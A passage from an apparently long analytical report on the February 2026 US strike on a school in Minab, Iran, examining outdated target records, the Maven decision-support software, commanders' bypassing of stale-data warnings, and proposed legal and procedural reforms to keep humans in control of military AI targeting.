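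A new database would not by itself have corrected the entry for the school, because moving an old record into newer software does not update it. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, the outdated intelligence on Iran came from both MIDB and MARS. As of June, at least two tools in which analysts comment on imagery were still not connected to the official database.

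The US military has updated old files before. In the mid-2010s, when some data on Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it. In 2017, as relations with North Korea worsened, they began updating several thousand outdated targets there, which took more than a year.

They also began to renew the Iranian files but did not finish before the war. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was over ten years old, according to CNN's sources, cited in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Analysts had started with mobile and more threatening sites, which was sensible because a missile launcher can move overnight and a naval base usually stays where it is. But this order left the fixed sites until last, including one that was no longer a base.

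Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, blames a shortage of targeting staff. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, he considers targeting a dying career field that declined over two decades while the armed forces concentrated on counterterrorism. He said he could barely find people for targeting posts as early as 2017. He also said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. If Shanahan is right, the shortage began years before Hegseth cut the civilian-protection staff and Centcom came to depend on Maven.

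### The last days before the strike

In late February the Trump administration ordered an overwhelming air assault, meant to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Officials involved in the inquiry said the order left less time to finalise the target list. The U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* quotes General Caine as saying that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

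Staff entered the school site into Maven under its old label, along with other possible targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven ranked a record that people had supplied; it did not find the building or misidentify it. The label probably raised the site's ranking, because it placed the school among the IRGC's naval forces, which were a high priority for Centcom.

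Staff used to spend hours preparing such a list, including working out how each target serves the operation's aims. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes. That figure does not show how long anyone spent checking whether the file's description of the building in Minab was correct.

CNN's sources described a target-development system with built-in warnings that marked a record as years old and in need of another look. Adding a site flagged this way to the strike list required a senior officer's approval. Three sources said that senior commanders had bypassed these warnings and approved strikes anyway. Two of them said the reason was "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the attack on the school.

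*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a further review that people normally carry out in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who notices an anomaly would usually request a computer-vision comparison of satellite images from different dates. It is unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab.

Target vetting checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. Under military doctrine, it is an "optional process" that the commander may start once the list is complete. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it before the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Centcom vetted targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it started this formal process. Senator Tim Kaine wrote to Hegseth in July about the school's inclusion on "lists of verified targets" (Office of Senator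 Kaine (2026)). If staff saw the site on a list with that label, they would have assumed that someone else had already checked it.

### Competing explanations

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blame human analysts and their database. They say the compound was a deliberate target, which staff had researched long in advance, while AI at that time mostly helped find unknown or moving targets. They say people missed the new walls and failed to record public information about the school. This account explains the false label well, and later reporting on the 2019 remark strengthened it. But Albergotti published it on 18 March, before the inquiry had reported, and it explains little about why the last checks failed.

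Officials who took part in the inquiry also cited over-reliance on AI. Some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag stale information or contradictions in a target's file, though it is not clear why. Failing to act because a machine has raised no alarm is a form of automation bias that the West Point experiment did not test. The evidence for it here is limited because the officials did not say whether the personnel who expected these warnings were the ones who handled the school's file.

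Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and a spokesperson said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them. The software may have met its specification while staff relied on it for a check that nobody had specified. In the Black Hawk shootdown, the F-15 pilots similarly relied on a rule that the helicopter crews no longer followed.

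The expectation was more reasonable if CNN's account is correct, because another system in the same process did warn about old records. No published report says whether those warnings appeared in Maven. Either they did and its users ignored them, or a warning about the building was lost between two systems, as one had been in 2019.

Time pressure from the administration and senior commanders best explains the decision to bypass the warnings. They decided when to start and how many targets to hit on the first day, while the analysts who had been updating the files needed more time. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, as saying that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". But haste in February cannot explain why reviewers left the entry unchanged in calmer years.

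The effect of losing civilian-protection staff is harder to judge. Hegseth's cuts had reduced Centcom's team from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. Planners had also decided not to involve the team in the operation, so the remaining specialist may never have had the chance. In these reviews, specialists map the civilians around a target, estimate how many are present and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Because they start from the civilian map, they depend less on the target's label than an analyst working from the target file, and might well have found a school that was operating openly. The officials were unsure that this would have been enough. With 1,000 targets to review, even the full team of ten would have had 100 each.

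The witnesses also have interests to protect. Centcom looks better if the DIA's data was at fault, the DIA looks better if Centcom skipped a check, and Palantir has a product to defend. People who lost their posts in civilian protection have reason to stress the cuts. Still, several groups describe the mislabelled record, the unconnected tools and the shortage of time, so these are the best-supported parts of the account.

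### The test for override

The checks in the Minab case give different results on the three-part test.

| Check | Written requirement | What reportedly happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the database after a site changes | Not public | One analyst used an unconnected tool, and later reviewers changed nothing | Possible override, unproven |
| Responding to warnings about old data | A senior officer had to approve the listing | Senior commanders approved it to save time | Probably a command decision |
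| Review 24 to 48 hours before a strike | Common practice, with no published rule | Unknown | Cannot be judged |
| Formal target vetting | Optional | Unknown whether Centcom started it | Not an override if Centcom skipped it |
| Civilian-harm review | Not mandatory, though routine in recent years | Nobody carried it out | Policy change |
| Asking Maven to detect stale intelligence | None known | Some staff assumed that it would | Mistaken reliance, not an override |
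| Verifying the target under the law of war | Binding in every attack | The UN mission found that US forces failed to do it | Strongest candidate for override |

The repeated failure to correct the database looks like more than one person's error. Nobody has published the reviewers' instructions. If reviewers were supposed to update the entry, several of them skipped that step over several years, which suggests a habit. If they were supposed only to comment on the image, they followed the procedure, and the fault lies with whoever designed two systems that could not exchange data.

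The warnings came closest to a specific human-control rule in this case, because they stopped the process until a senior officer made a judgement. If that officer could knowingly accept an old record, the approval was a use of authority, however bad the decision. The approval would have been a formality, like the initials on the night shift's boxes, if officers had cleared hundreds of warnings in a batch without looking at the files. The system's logs would show how many warnings each officer cleared, and how quickly.

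The civilian-harm review reverses the usual pattern because routine had added a protection that the rules did not require. Officials then removed most of its staff and kept the rest out of the planning. They did not have to repeal anything to end the review because it existed only as a practice.

The legal duty to verify a target is different, since neither a commander nor a president can waive it. In Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a former senior defence official described how it could become ineffective. Specialists designate a building years in advance, with several layers of oversight, and then perhaps nobody examines it again until a strike is being considered. This works if the later reviewers start afresh. But if they treat the old designation as proof of verification, while the specialists count on the later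 review to catch any changes, nobody verifies the building's current status. If that was Centcom's normal practice, routine would have overridden the legal duty. If senior officers abandoned verification only for the first day of this war, it was an unlawful command decision and not a routine.

An investigator also needs the doctrine in force on 28 February. The Pentagon approved the new edition, which warns about over-reliance on AI, two months later, so Centcom's staff could not have violated that warning. The word "optional" apparently also comes from the new edition, and an earlier text may have been stricter about vetting.

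All of this is consistent with the official promise that a human decides. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Centcom, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision on Minab, according to EconoTimes. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* finds nothing in the reporting to suggest that an AI system chose the school independently. Someone authorized to approve the target very probably did so, relying on a file that was years out of date.

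### Whether the same error was likely without AI

People created the false label and failed to correct it. Without AI, a staff working from printed lists in 2026 would still have found the site listed as an IRGC naval facility, and a lawyer reading that description would have had no reason to object. Mistaken strikes also have a long history. Lawfare cites the US strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and argues that the fault lies with the Defense Department whether or not it used AI.

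What AI may have changed is how many such records became strikes on a single day. The expected number of wrong strikes can be written as

wrong strikes = targets × share of records that are wrong × share of errors that the checks miss

Suppose 1% of the records on a target list are wrong. With 200 targets and checks that catch 90% of errors, the expected number of wrong strikes is 200 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.2. With 1,000 targets and the same checks, the expected number is 1. If haste reduces the catch rate to 50%, it rises to 5. The error rates are invented, since nobody has published the real ones, but the example shows how a tool can add to the harm without introducing any errors. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) makes a similar argument in legal terms, that AI systems amplify and institutionalise existing failures.

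How much of this increase is due to Maven depends on what leaders would have done without it. They might have ordered the same assault with even less thorough checks, and the school would probably still have been hit. Or they might have settled for fewer targets on the first day, which would have given analysts more time to review the fixed sites. General Caine said that hundreds of the opening targets were preplanned, and the United States had kept such lists for decades, so a very large first day of strikes was possible without AI. But leaders can much more easily ask for 1,000 targets at a few days' notice when a list takes minutes to prepare.

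Albergotti goes further and writes that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software can process far more information than analysts can, and an internet search alone could have revealed the school. That is plausible for software that has been set up to look for such errors. Centcom had advanced software in February, and the site still passed through it with the wrong label. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. The Pentagon could run this function on the 28 February target list and have analysts check the results by hand to learn how many other records were wrong that morning.

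## Attempts to secure human control through written procedure

Required checks can become useless through habit, and better habits might prevent this. Lawyers, researchers, officers and legislators have proposed many procedures for this purpose, from scripts for legal advisers to limits on speed. They support these proposals mainly with legal analysis, expert opinion and the history of accidents. Nobody appears to have published a trial of any of these procedures in a working targeting cell.

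### Legal duties at each step

Legal debate about military AI has concentrated on autonomous weapons, but *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) examines decision support in targeting. The law of war already requires staff to verify a target, take precautions and weigh civilian harm, but it lets armed forces decide who does each task and when. One solution is to assign every duty to a named person at a specific step in the targeting cycle. Under this rule, the file in the warehouse case could not leave vetting until an analyst had recorded what the building was used for that week and how they knew. It could not leave validation until a lawyer had written why the expected harm to people in the clinic was not excessive. An investigator could then see which duty someone had skipped.

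The written reasons matter because software tends to reduce the question to a number. Dorsey (2025) argues in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* that over-reliance on computer models can displace the judgement that the law requires and make civilian harm seem normal. She recommends preserving a place for human reasoning in targeting. HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, gives a similar warning in a policy note but accepts that these tools can sometimes help protect civilians. A ceiling such as Israel's 20 civilians per strike makes the problem worse, because an officer can compare an estimate with the ceiling in seconds without asking whether the particular target is worth those deaths.

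Commanders and their lawyers would have to enforce such rules under pressure to finish the target list. Writing reasons for 1,000 targets, at five minutes each, would take a lawyer about 83 hours. A legal office short of time would probably paste a standard paragraph into every file. An inspector could detect this by comparing the wording across files.

### The AutoPractices toolkit

The AutoPractices Project at the University of Southern Denmark based its toolkit, *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), on proposals from 49 people who work on military AI. They included lawyers, current and former military personnel, engineers and academics, among them Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, and Dorsey.

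Nadibaidze (2025), in *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up*, describes how a team developed a toolkit. Between October 2024 and March 2025, the team surveyed contributors with open-ended questions and interviewed some of them individually. The researchers sorted the answers into eight themes and discussed them at two workshops. Contributors later commented on a draft of the toolkit.

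The toolkit covers a system from the decision to develop it to its retirement. As far as possible, units in operation would use a system only in the circumstances its developers had planned for, and they would watch for signs of error. Staff would have ways to slow it down, override it or switch it off, and several operators might review each targeting decision. They would log the targeting process and record malfunctions, as an aircraft's black box does. They would also keep evaluating the software and report back to its testers, because a system that learns from new data in the field may no longer behave as it did in testing.

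The contributors recognise that people can follow such practices in form only. They warn against testing a system merely by working through a legal and ethical checklist, and Nadibaidze warns against reducing a person's role to a veto or nominal approval.

This method can collect recommendations from experienced people but cannot establish whether they work. The team invited the contributors and did not publish how many came from each profession, so readers cannot tell how many had worked in a targeting cell. Most of the answers concerned the early stages of a system's life, and the advice for units in operation fills less than two pages. The practices are also not binding. A government would have to turn them into orders with specific requirements, because a commander acting at almost any speed could claim to be showing "tactical patience", one of the toolkit's recommendations.

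### Minimum review times and daily caps

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US policy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before each lethal engagement by an autonomous weapon. Operational commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that cannot tolerate delay would be exempt. The group says people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and gain little after seven. It cites a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars and a Canadian report on combat identification.

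A five-second minimum might help an air-defence crew. The group says the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, although the British inquiry put the time at about a minute. But the minimum would not help an analyst trying to establish whether a warehouse still holds missiles, and the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each target would have exceeded it.

A longer minimum review time for decision support would be easy to enforce, because software could keep the approval button inactive until the time had passed. Analysts could still wait without looking at anything, or open ten files at once so that the waiting periods overlapped. Commanders would be most tempted to waive the minimum when the pace was fastest and checks were most likely to fail. A waiver would at least record who had dropped the check, which would make dropping it a policy change instead of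 an override.

Anna Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that time limits may help but are unlikely to be enough. In her example, software designed to detect threatening movement misidentifies a civilian whose disability affects how they walk. An officer who shares the assumptions about normal movement built into the software may not notice the mistake, however long they look.

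A daily cap on targets would reduce the workload. Suppose two analysts each spend 30 minutes on every file. With 20 people always on duty, the cell can check 20 × 1,440 ÷ 60 = 480 files a day, so a cap above 480 would allow more targets than the staff can check. But a commander who sets the cap can also raise it. Israel's leadership set a daily limit on the number of civilians at risk and removed it two days later. Units might also count a whole compound as one target to stay under the cap, which would make it harder to notice a school inside the fence. An outside office, such as an inspector general, would have to define what counts as a target and do the counting.

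### A second source independent of the tool

A writer for The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, drafted five procedures for units that receive AI recommendations, including from an ally's system. In one, a legal officer asks the commander five questions, starting with whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. Another requires a second person to authorise strikes above a set threshold, such as a given level of expected civilian harm. A third flags recommendations that rely on suspect training data or a recently updated model. A flagged strike can still go ahead, but it requires more paperwork and can lead to a review afterwards.

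In the article's opening scenario, the commander has 90 seconds to authorise a strike and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. That leaves six seconds for each of the five questions and its answer. The legal officer could answer from memory but could not open a second source, so the independent evidence would have to be in the file before the 30 seconds began.

If the rule about a second authoriser depends on the estimate of civilian harm, it can fail when a wrong label makes that estimate too low. For example, a school listed as a naval facility might never reach the threshold. Choosing some files at random for a second review would avoid this. The writer presents all five procedures as drafts for units to try before their next exercise.

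Members of both parties in the US have drafted a bill with a similar requirement, according to 72news, a Russian regional site relaying an Axios report. For the first five years, commanders would have to confirm AI-proposed targets with independent data, except in missile defence. The law's definitions would have to rule out confirmation from a shared database, as in Minab, and settle whether a target that staff entered into the software themselves counts as AI-proposed.

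Intelligence staff from another agency could enforce a rule requiring a second source by refusing to pass any file that lacked one. Commanders who wanted faster output would have a reason to bypass the agency or lower the standard. The Israeli military reportedly lowered its standard from two human sources to one.

### Certification and records

Crew certification would require analysts to show, before they work on real targets, that they can catch a tool's mistakes. The exam's content matters, since the *Vincennes* held the highest readiness ratings when it shot down the airliner.

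Another Patriot accident suggests that crews need to rehearse any change of status that a new safeguard creates. Americans for Responsible Innovation, drawing on Hawley's work, reports that after the Tornado shootdown the Army put launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Before the second fatal shootdown, an officer ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them. The order automatically triggered an engagement; he either had not known it would or had forgotten.

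Certificates also go out of date. Developers revised Maven every 90 days during the Army's exercises, and an analyst trained on one version might not know the faults of the next. If each service ran its own exams, a headquarters short of analysts would have an incentive to push for easy tests and certificate extensions. An outside examiner could reduce that pressure.

The US policy group also wants software to be certified before the Pentagon awards a contract. Each system would come with a "model card", a standard document describing its training data, known failures and unsuitable uses. Some Centcom personnel believed that Maven would flag stale intelligence, and such a card might have corrected them if they had read it. But contractors have an interest in making the card look good, and the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing has lost half its staff. The AutoPractices contributors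 recommend independent audits instead of relying on vendors' claims.

Inspectors could use logs to check whether these safeguards work. The software would record every suggestion, who accepted or refused it, how long they took and which sources they opened. Refused suggestions are especially useful because they show which errors people caught. To find out what people miss, inspectors could plant files with known errors in an exercise. If they planted ten, a reviewer who catches half of all errors would have a 0.1% chance of catching them all (0.5¹⁰), while one who catches 90% would have a 35% chance.

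An inspector general would need direct access to the logs, because the unit would want its record to look good. If superiors judged analysts by how often they refused suggestions, analysts might refuse a few harmless ones each day to appear careful.

### The case for control by design

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, thinks armed forces trust last-moment approval by operators too much. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, he argues that the operator's veto is the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's error, because an operator in combat has little time, is under stress and has no more information than the system.

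Santoro gives the example of a white van that might carry either fighters or civilians. Soldiers judge it by its movements, timing and distance from known threats. Santoro argues that if these cues are consistent enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model. If the situation is too unusual for the model, he argues, a tired soldier is unlikely to do better. He concludes that leaders should decide in advance how to balance missed threats against wrongful attacks.

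Decision theory offers a simple way to express that balance. Let p be the probability that the van is hostile, w the cost of attacking a harmless van and m the cost of letting a hostile one go. Attacking has the lower expected cost when

p > w ÷ (w + m)

If leaders treat a wrongful attack as nine times worse than a missed threat, soldiers should attack only when the probability that the target is a threat is above 90%. Setting this threshold in advance would stop soldiers from each choosing their own under stress. But the law requires people to weigh the expected civilian harm of each attack against its military advantage, and both can change from one target to the next. Dorsey's objection to reducing this judgement to a calculation therefore applies to a fixed threshold.

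Santoro would still have operators monitor the system for unusual patterns and step in if it seemed to be failing, but they would not approve each target. Engineers, procurement officers and commanders would all be accountable, and those who ignored a known fault would face heavier consequences than those who made an honest mistake. He considers this compatible with Directive 3000.09, which does not specify when people must exercise judgement.

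The Tornado shootdown supports part of his case, because the crew had little chance of correcting bad classification rules in a minute. But specialists had written those rules in advance, and the rules were wrong for Iraq, so control by design still depends on the quality of the design.

Santoro's premise about information is also much weaker for fixed targets. Analysts may have days to examine a building and can consult sources the software never used. In Minab, public business listings included the school. Monitoring for unusual patterns would probably not have found the error, because one outdated record among 1,000 targets does not create a pattern.

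Americans for Responsible Innovation agrees that design largely determines whether people can supervise a system properly. However, it argues that machine-learning systems can fail without warning in unfamiliar conditions and that opponents can deliberately cause such failures. It therefore wants a person to be able to interrupt an attack. The AutoPractices contributors also strongly emphasize early design choices but keep the operator's power to override the system.

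Users can also change a tool's settings after the designers have finished. Israeli staff reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold on slow days. An armed force that relied on a tool's design would need a written rule on who may change such a threshold, and routine could weaken that rule as well.

### Reforms after the February 2026 strikes

MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes three Senate bills. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that a separate provision is part of the annual defence bill. The table also lists changes within the Pentagon and at Palantir.

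| Measure | Content | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir's re-review function | Re-examines the intelligence behind a target | Added after the strike; no published test |
| Joint targeting doctrine | Warns against over-reliance on AI output | Approved in April |
| Directive 3000.09 | Update that the president ordered by 3 September | No public version |
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Bars autonomous systems from lethal strikes without human authorisation | Introduced in March; no enactment reported |
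| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Requires senior approval for certain "high-consequence actions" involving AI | Introduced on 2 June; no enactment reported |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act (Schiff) | Requires a responsible commander, records of target selection and new reviews after major software changes | Introduced on 8 June; no enactment reported |
| Kelly provision | Keeps people in authority over lethal force | Added to the defence bill in June; bill apparently still unsettled |

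The bills differ in how much they would affect decision support. Slotkin's ban would probably have changed nothing in Minab, where a person very likely approved the target. The HALO Act goes further by requiring records that investigators could use after an attack and by protecting whistleblowers. Schiff said lethal decisions should stay under meaningful human control (Güldoğan, 2026, *US senator introduces legislation to establish AI safeguards for Pentagon operations*). But his bill covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so the Pentagon could argue that it does not apply to targeting software like Maven. The records it requires are also meant for review after an engagement, so they might leave out suggestions that staff refused.

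The new doctrine has a gap too, since it apparently leaves formal target vetting optional.

Congress continued to discuss the matter without settling it. In July Wilbanks and Chappell welcomed the Senate's efforts but found important gaps in the protection of civilians (*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, 2026). On 16 September witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). In October the Center for American Progress was still urging legislators to add safeguards to the defence bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). On 2 November Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn published questions for Pentagon officials about AI targeting and the existing protections against civilian harm (*Questions for Congress*, 2026).

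Palantir's new function is the most direct technical response to the error in Minab, but the only public evidence that it works is an anonymous remark that it had caught some anomalies. A proper test would also count the errors it missed and its false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 records were wrong, and the software flagged 8 of them along with 10% of the 990 correct ones, staff would receive 107 alerts, of which 99 would be false. Analysts who saw about twelve false alarms for every real one might soon start dismissing alerts without checking them.
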